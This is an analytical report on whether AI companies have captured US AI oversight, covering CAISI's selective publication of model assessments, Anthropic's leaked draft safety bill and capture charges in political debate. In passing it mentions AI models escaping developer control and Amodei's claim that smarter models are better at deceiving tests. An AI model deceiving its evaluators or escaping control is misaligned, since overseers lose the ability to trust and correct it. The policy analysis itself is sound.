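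The centre quickly assessed the first of the three models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, a week after the reported order. It finished its 21-page report on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The June order may have covered only American companies' models, it may have covered every model but allowed exceptions, or officials may have relaxed it in July. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish where possible and praising its comparisons of Chinese and American models. Such a comparison appeared three weeks later, although this does not establish that the letter caused it. The written order, if there is one, would show which explanation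 is right.

As of early December 2026, NIST lists no full assessment of an American company's model since the centre was renamed in June 2025. The latest one on its list is a joint test with the British institute from the Biden years. The list may omit some assessments. In the year between the renaming and the June 2026 order to stop publishing, the centre published two reports on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. The order therefore cannot be the original cause of the imbalance.

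The centre has published some measurements of American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%, and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The centre tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, presumably with the companies' help. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, but does not name the models.

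These comparisons mostly make the American companies look good. Their models were more capable than GLM-5.2 and answered fewer sensitive biology questions. Those findings may be accurate, but readers learn little about the flaws in American models from a comparison with a weaker Chinese one.

Favourable findings about American models can still reach the public through the companies. Mitchell's July article reports that in June, when Anthropic was trying to end the export controls on its models, it said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's own account is not public, so readers can't tell whether it listed exceptions. If companies are allowed to describe the centre's findings but the centre isn't allowed to publish them, the public will hear praise more often than criticism even when the testers have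 been candid, and companies will benefit whether or not they asked for this arrangement.

The centre has also apparently stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna's letter cites press reports that the latest evaluations leave them out, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. The omission is hard to explain as a favour to American developers, who would benefit from such findings about their Chinese competitors.

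### Which facts fit which explanation

Industry capture, political control, national-security secrecy and lack of capacity could each explain part of this record, and more than one may apply.

| Fact | Industry capture | Political control | National-security secrecy | Lack of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: industry-friendly mandate | Fits if companies asked for it | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
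| April 2026: Burns dropped over reported ties to Anthropic | Does not fit capture by Anthropic, but could fit pressure from its rivals | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| May 2026: announcement of test agreements deleted | Fits poorly, because testing continued | Fits | Fits poorly, because the page contained no findings | Does not fit |
| June 2026: order to stop publishing | Fits in part, because companies avoid public criticism | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
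| July 2026: Fall leaves | No known link to companies | Fits if officials pushed Fall out | Does not fit | Fits if the centre struggles to keep leaders |
| Since June 2025: no full assessment of an American model listed | Fits | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part |
| Since July 2026: no censorship findings | Fits poorly | Fits only if the administration changed its mind | Fits poorly | Fits if the centre dropped work to save time |
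| October and November 2026: officials answer to the White House | Fits only if companies steer the White House | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part, if the aim was better coordination |

Political control fits more of these facts than any other explanation. But it is also the loosest explanation, because almost anything an administration does to its own agency counts as control. It is convincing here because reporters have named officials who gave orders, such as Cairncross, and described their reasons. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic also gave it a motive to remove Burns, even if no company asked it to.

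Capture by one of Anthropic's rivals remains possible. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon took safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so a company can bring complaints about another developer to a cabinet member. But Axios reported this in June, two months after Burns's removal, and connects it with the dispute over Anthropic's models. Reporting a real danger would also be in the public interest. To show that a rival caused the removal, an investigator would need evidence of a message or meeting before the decision, and evidence that the White House acted on it.

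Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the June order. The executive order set up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and officials worried that criminals or hostile states would misuse models such as Mythos. According to Budd's letter, the order also lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials who wanted to please the companies would be unlikely to let a spy agency withhold test results from them. But secrecy cannot explain everything that is missing. Five weeks after the reported order, the centre published exact cyber scores for three American models, so officials did not consider all such figures too dangerous to release.

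The centre also has a small budget and staff, which could explain shallow tests and long delays. But this is a poor explanation for the lack of any listed reports on American models, because the centre wrote a full report on GLM-5.2 in 22 days and has completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers.

The choice of Chinese models has a simple practical explanation that none of the four describes well. The centre could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai. It needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and the developer may insist on confidentiality. If the agreements require confidentiality, American companies would be partly responsible for the imbalance, although many organisations would ask for the same terms to protect trade secrets.

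American developers also have a commercial reason to welcome critical reports on Chinese models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* cites data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many AI models, showing that Chinese models' share of weekly American use had stayed above 30% since February 2026, up from an average of 11% a year earlier. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the push to restrict these models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. But the centre's assessments don't fit that motive well, because a business looking for a cheap model could read the findings on GLM-5.2 as a recommendation. The centre found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that no publicly available attack hijacked it.

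### The three-part test applied

**The diagnosis meets the standard of a refutable account of the public interest.** That account could be wrong, and people can check the centre's record against it, though so far only in part. The centre has agreements with five large developers, which often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the kind of access a serious tester needs. Nobody outside government can tell whether the centre puts comparable effort into each company's models or reports every danger to officials. But the public record shows that the centre treats American and Chinese models differently when it publishes.

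**The evidence suggests a shift away from the public interest and toward the industry.** The public has lost independent information about American models, and their developers have avoided public criticism from a government body. The executive order also became lighter before Trump signed it. Gizmodo reports that companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, while an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. On the other hand, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models in June, a much harsher step than publishing a critical report. No evidence has emerged that the centre's testers softened a finding, and its private reports may be as frank as ever.

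A firmer verdict on this part would require someone to read the unpublished reports. A critic could argue that a testing body that publishes nothing critical about American companies has moved in their favour, but the public series of reports on American models was very short to begin with. Keeping the unpublished reports private for a time would protect people if they mostly describe unrepaired weaknesses that attackers could use, but there is little justification for secrecy if they mostly contain general findings like those in the GLM-5.2 report.

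**The evidence does not show industry action and intent that plausibly caused the shift.** The best evidence of pressure concerns the executive order. The Next Web reports that the May draft would have given the centre a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government, and that "Silicon Valley allies" inside the administration lobbied against it. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the order might dull America's edge in AI, and signed a different version in June.

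This sequence shows that people sympathetic to the industry wanted lighter rules and then got them. It doesn't show that a company asked them to act, or that Trump would otherwise have signed the stricter draft. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger centre only days before the order to stop publishing. It may have said something different in private, but without evidence of that, its public request counts against the idea that it wanted the centre silenced.

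Some critics make the larger claim that companies control the centre through their influence on the White House. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, Transformer counted several business leaders among the people the president was listening to. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) notes that Trump announced the new task force on AI policy the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests", along with its gutting of agencies and its contradictory impulses on regulation. If the claim is true, the October move would increase the companies' influence over testing. Proving it would require separate evidence that connects the companies' access to the president with a decision about the centre.

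On the public record, nobody has shown that the industry captured the US centre. The evidence of political control is much stronger. The centre's publications favour American companies, but the cause is unknown.

### Records that would settle the question

| What is unknown | Record that would help | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether companies asked for the 2025 mandate | Drafts of the mandate and companies' messages about it | The Commerce Department's inspector general, or a congressional committee |
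| Whether companies can delay or block publication | The access agreements, in their 2024 and 2026 versions | The inspector general, a committee, or any of the five companies |
| Whether testers softened their findings | Unpublished reports, with dated drafts and technical notes | The inspector general, using staff with security clearances |
| Whether companies asked for cuts | Redaction requests, with the reasons and decisions | The inspector general |
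| Who wanted the June order, and what it covered | The written order and messages from the weeks before it | A committee, or the inspector general for Commerce's copies |
| Why the administration dropped Burns | Personnel files, planned recusals, and logs of meetings with other AI companies | A committee for White House records, the inspector general for Commerce's |
| Whether Fall left freely | The terms of appointment and the resignation letter | The inspector general, or Fall |

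The access agreements are the best place to start, because they are short and could change the diagnosis. If they give each company a veto over reports on its models, the companies demanded that veto, and the centre had drafted reports it wanted to publish, there would be documentary evidence of a company's action and its effect. That evidence would come close to meeting the last part of the test for any report that had no good reason to stay private. If the agreements let the centre publish and the White House stopped it, political control would be the better explanation. If the centre never tried to publish a report on an American model, nobody would have needed to stop it, and investigators would have to ask why it never tried.

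Comparing the 2024 and 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially useful, because both the administration's instructions and the companies' wishes shaped the new versions. The negotiating drafts could show which changes came from the administration and which from the companies. If the new versions give testers more access, that would be evidence against capture.

Recusals could help explain Burns's removal. Officials who join the government from a company can agree to stay out of decisions that affect it. If Burns had agreed to stay out of all work on Anthropic, concern about a conflict of interest would be a weaker reason for removing him, and political hostility toward the company would be a more likely one. If he had refused, even an administration with no quarrel with Anthropic might have chosen someone else. The recusals of staff who had worked at OpenAI would show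 whether officials applied the same standard to both companies.

An inspector general has a legal right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from companies, but has no such authority over the White House. Moving the centre's senior officials there could therefore keep some future records from the inspector general. A congressional committee can demand White House records, although a president may resist by claiming executive privilege. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the removals, the deleted page and the halt to publication, but as a member of the minority party he could not compel an answer. A subpoena would need the approval of the committee's chair or a majority of its members.

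### What silence can prove

Neither the government nor the companies have explained much of this record. ABC News reports that the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. This silence is weak evidence of capture, because a captured centre and a politically directed one would probably both be silent. Suppose, for illustration, that a captured centre would publish no full assessment of an American model 95% of the time and a politically directed one 90% of the time. An investigator who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would put the chance of capture at 51% after finding no such assessment.

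The quality of the testing also cannot be judged from the centre's silence. The absence of published criticism does not mean that the centre found American models safe or that it missed their flaws, so it is unfair for companies to cite it as proof of safety or for critics to cite it as proof of leniency.

The lack of any published message from a company does not clear the companies either. Outsiders have not seen the centre's correspondence, so they would not expect to know about such a message even if it existed. The lack of one would count in the companies' favour only after someone, such as an inspector general, had searched complete records and found none.

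A refusal to answer is more informative when the question doesn't involve security. Officials can have good reasons to withhold details of a cyber weakness, but it is much harder to see why national security would prevent them from saying who ordered the removal of a press release, or whether Fall's appointment had an end date. If officials refused a committee's direct request for these facts, security would become a less convincing explanation for the rest of their silence. The refusal would still be little evidence of capture, because officials who wanted to hide a purely political decision would refuse too.

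## Judging capture claims made in political argument

Most people come across the term "regulatory capture" in political argument, where speakers use it to discredit a rule or the people who want it. Coglianese observes in The Regulatory Review that people on the left see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict laws that burden small firms and new competitors. Both groups made the charge about AI in autumn 2026, often against the same company, Anthropic.

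Most capture claims made in political argument concern proposed rules. A critic can show who asked for a rule and who would gain from it, but no regulator has yet made a decision under it to compare with a benchmark.

### Charges from opponents of new rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known charge in a post on X in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. In this report's terms, he was alleging entry-barrier capture.

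David Sacks renewed his claim of regulatory capture in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks thought someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had prompted the new calls for reform. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and government power to block the training or release of a model. Sacks also called this plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses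 now use.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson makes the case at greater length in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He begins with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier", and says the same thing is now happening in AI. His main evidence is that Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between competitors about how fast each will move, because such talks could otherwise break antitrust law. He adds that audits cost a large company little, that Amodei's essay does not mention product liability, and that investors in Anthropic also fund groups campaigning for AI regulation. He expects Meta, whose open models compete with Anthropic's, to suffer most.

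Erickson names a likely victim, which makes his claim easier to test than most. His point about antitrust is also reasonable, since an agreement between leading firms to slow down could harm their customers. But an agreement that bound only the leaders would help Meta catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also held back their rivals, so a critic needs to know which firms the rules would cover. The comparison with the airline board adds little, because even in that case researchers have not shown that the airlines' actions explain the board's policy.

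The argument that fixed costs burden smaller firms more depends on which firms are exempt. Suppose independent evaluation costs $4 million a year and a rule exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. The smallest firms pay nothing, and a firm just above the line pays 0.8% of its revenue, a modest disadvantage against larger rivals. The exemption would not fully address Sacks's objection, though, because a large bank that customises a model for its own staff might have revenue far above $500 million.

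The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit from the November plan, but its better argument is about competence. Amodei has written that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, so officials may be unable to tell which models are safe. If so, the plan could fail even if no company influenced anyone, so this argument is an objection to the policy, not evidence of capture.

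### Charges from people who want stricter rules

Critics on the left agree that the companies have too much influence, but they want more regulation. Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic filed the article, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, under "Regulatory capture".

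In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of the argument, Karpf (2026) criticises comparing METR's evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors are effective because the government can seriously penalise a bank that ignores them, and METR has no such power behind it. Karpf also notes that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its sale of shares to the public.

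This is close to a charge of corrosive capture, because Karpf fears that voluntary monitoring will replace enforceable rules. The observation about penalties is correct, and anyone can check it. It shows that the monitoring is weak, but a company could offer weak monitoring without reducing what any regulator does. A capture claim would also need evidence that officials dropped or softened a binding rule because the voluntary scheme existed.

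### How the companies and their defenders reply

Amodei told Sacks in October 2025 that California's SB 53, an AI transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Lawfare likewise describes him as repeatedly stressing that regulation should place fewer burdens on small companies not working at the frontier. This is a good reply to the charge that regulation creates barriers to entry, as long as the laws Anthropic actually asks for keep such exemptions.

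Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) replies by appealing to consistency, saying that Anthropic has long advocated regulation even when this led people to accuse it of "regulatory capture". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements, because a company that was only pretending would want to avoid them. VandeHei and Allen mention one that outsiders could try to verify, a six-week delay in starting to train Anthropic's next model.

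The November essay also addresses Erickson's point about liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Erickson had treated silence on this subject as a sign of self-interest, so the statement should count somewhat in Anthropic's favour, though what the company asks legislators to write into a bill would count for more.

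Alexander (2026) offers a broader defence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

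This is strong evidence against the theory that the companies invented the danger to obtain regulation. It is weaker evidence about any particular rule, because someone can sincerely fear AI and still ask for a law that suits their company.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing legislators a draft law on AI safety. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relays the story, which cited three people who knew of the effort. The 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, soon spread online. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found that it had no sponsor or bill number and never mentioned Anthropic. It was also unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

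Anthropic has since confirmed its role. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices" (quoted at length in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful models and require outside evaluators to assess them every 180 days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that developers could pay these evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk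 of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposing parties, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft better on companies' security, on escaped models and on AI that speeds up AI research. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who can certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never add any. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer,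 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's public proposals provide a second comparison. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for binding regulation modelled on aviation safety, and Quartz (2026) reported the company's position on state laws.

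| Issue | Anthropic's proposals, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Stay in place unless a federal law is at least as rigorous | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators who register and certify themselves | Mandatory testing and audits, with evaluators also working inside the companies |
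| Blocking a model | Government can block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism | Commerce must convince a court that grave harm is imminent | Government can block training or release |

On all three issues, the draft Anthropic shared privately was more lenient toward developers than its public proposals before and afterwards. A company's public support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to the terms it will seek. In an earlier example, OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act.

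### What the draft proves

Anthropic gave legislators specific wording on the law that would govern it, and has said so. The draft proves the last part of the three-part test, that a company acted. Critics of testing bodies rarely have evidence this good, since they usually have to infer from a result that a company asked for it.

The draft does not prove that regulation shifted, because nobody has adopted it. When VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December, Congress had passed no new AI law since Amodei's September essay. The state laws that the draft would override still apply, and no official has changed a test or a threshold because of it.

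The company's intent is partly documented. Anthropic plainly wanted legislators to consider these terms, but Cimino gives public-spirited reasons for them. He says the damage thresholds come from California law, that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, and that some members of Congress have strong reservations about any bill that does not limit state or federal regulation. The fear of abuse is credible, because the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June during a wider dispute with the company. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company "focused on protecting itself", which is compatible with Cimino's account, because a safeguard against political favouritism can serve both Anthropic and the public.

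If legislators adopted the draft unchanged, their decision could support a charge of corrosive capture, because even a new federal law can weaken regulation by overriding state law. The draft would replace state rules such as Illinois's coming audit requirement with more frequent assessments, but the evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. His worry is realistic, as shown by the private auditors in Gujarat, whom factories chose and paid.

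A high bar for blocking a model could have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next two years. The expected loss is 500 lives, ten times the draft's threshold of 50, yet a judge might refuse to call the danger imminent. Officials who expected to lose such cases would bring few of them. Their restraint would look like the regulator's choice, although the wording of the law would be the cause.

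The text gives less support to the charge that Anthropic wants to keep out competitors. It includes a $500 million revenue test, and safety advocates complain that it requires too little of large developers. Two details do lend the charge some support. The computing threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so the law would cover more models. The count also includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular use), so a firm that fine-tuned a large open model might fall under the law, depending on how officials read the word "trained". That would give Sacks's worry about custom models some basis, and legislators could remove that basis with one sentence.

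After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws to leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. Cimino also agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never blocks one. He maintained that the draft would leave the government's national-security powers and export controls intact. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but the final wording will matter more than either description.

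### "Reverse regulatory capture"

Some defenders of regulation reply that companies and investors also have an interest in making accusations of capture. In what they call "reverse regulatory capture", an industry that wants to avoid a rule claims that other companies have captured the rule, and legislators who distrust big business then reject it. The argument fairly demands equal scepticism. People who suspect Anthropic because it might gain from an audit requirement should also suspect investors who might gain from having no audits.

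Equal scepticism does not show who is right, because a speaker with an interest in the outcome can still tell the truth. Suppose investors who would lose money under a rule call it captured in 90% of cases where it is and 80% of cases where it is not. Someone who put the probability of capture at 20% should raise it only to 22% after hearing them. The accusation itself provides almost no information, but the evidence offered with it may be very informative. Sacks's argument about fixed costs would be just as good or bad if a professor with no investments had made it.

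The same reasoning applies to companies that support regulation. Nearly everyone, including AI developers, wants rules against helping people make biological weapons, so a developer's support for such a rule is no sign of capture. Sacks has also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". An investigator could check this factual claim by looking at METR's donors and its staff's financial interests.

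The name "reverse regulatory capture" is misleading, because a company that defeats a proposal by persuading legislators has not taken control of a regulator. The tactic becomes corrosive capture only if companies repeatedly use it to make officials weaken or abandon rules that the public needs. The lobbying inside the administration against the May 2026 draft of the executive order on AI is a possible case. Attributing the draft's defeat to reverse capture would require evidence that companies were behind the lobbying, that the lobbying included the accusation of capture, and that this accusation changed Trump's mind.

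One useful check is whether a person held the same view before they had a financial reason to. Alexander applies it to the heads of AI companies, who gave their warnings before their companies existed. People who accuse those companies of capture should accept the same check. A second check is whether they object when a rule favours their own side.

### From "captured" to "abolish"

Speakers who say that an industry has captured a regulation often conclude that the government should scrap it. Carpenter and Moss trace this inference to Stigler. If industries normally acquire regulation for their own benefit, then better officials will not help for long, and repeal looks like the natural remedy.

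Concluding that there should be no law requires two further premises, that the regulation does more harm than good and that no repair would be better than abolition. Opponents of Amodei's plan have not established either. If small developers cannot afford audits, legislators could exempt them, pay for their audits from a common fund, or limit the law to models above a certain capability level. Sacks's argument supports any of these changes at least as well as it supports having no law.

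Repeal can also do more than the word "abolish" suggests. Suppose Congress passed Anthropic's draft, and the law proved too weak to stop a dangerous model. Repealing it would end the federal assessments but could also let states enforce their own rules again. People who wanted stricter regulation might then favour repeal, and large developers might fight it.

### Seven questions for any claim of capture

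A reader can test a public claim of capture by asking:

1. Which body has the industry captured, or which body does the speaker expect it to capture?
2. Which decision shows this?
3. What would the body have done if it served the public?
4. What changed, and did the change favour the industry?
5. What did a company do to bring it about?
6. What else could explain it?
7. What evidence would make the speaker withdraw the claim?

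The table applies them to Sacks's charge against the November plan and to the safety advocates' charge that Anthropic's draft would weaken oversight for the company's benefit. Hashim does not call the second charge one of capture, but it is the same kind of accusation.

| Question | Sacks on the November plan | Safety advocates on the draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Body | None yet; a future federal regulator | None yet; the Commerce Department if the draft became law |
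| Decision | None; Amodei made a proposal | None; Anthropic shared a draft |
| Benchmark | Not stated, though the objection implies rules that start-ups can afford | The FRONTIER Act, introduced before the draft leaked |
| Change | No rule has changed | No rule has changed |
| Company's action | A public essay | Specific wording given privately to congressional offices |
| Rival explanation | Amodei believes the danger is real, and any audit has fixed costs | Fear of political abuse, thresholds taken from California law, and a wish to win votes |
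| What would refute it | Anthropic backs a law that exempts small developers and custom models | Anthropic asks legislators for licensed evaluators and a lower bar for blocking models |

Neither charge establishes capture, because no regulator has done anything yet. The charge against the draft is better supported, since it rests on a text that anyone can compare with an earlier bill and on an action that the company admits. Sacks has identified a real cost but has not shown that Anthropic wants small firms to bear it. His case would be much stronger if Anthropic opposed an exemption for custom models.

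The FRONTIER Act may be the first real test of both charges. Investigators could compare its later versions with Anthropic's draft and with the company's requests to the bill's sponsors. If, after meeting Anthropic, the sponsors made it harder to block a model and had no other reason for the change, critics would have evidence that the company had influenced a law. If the sponsors added costs for small developers at Anthropic's request, that would support Sacks's charge.
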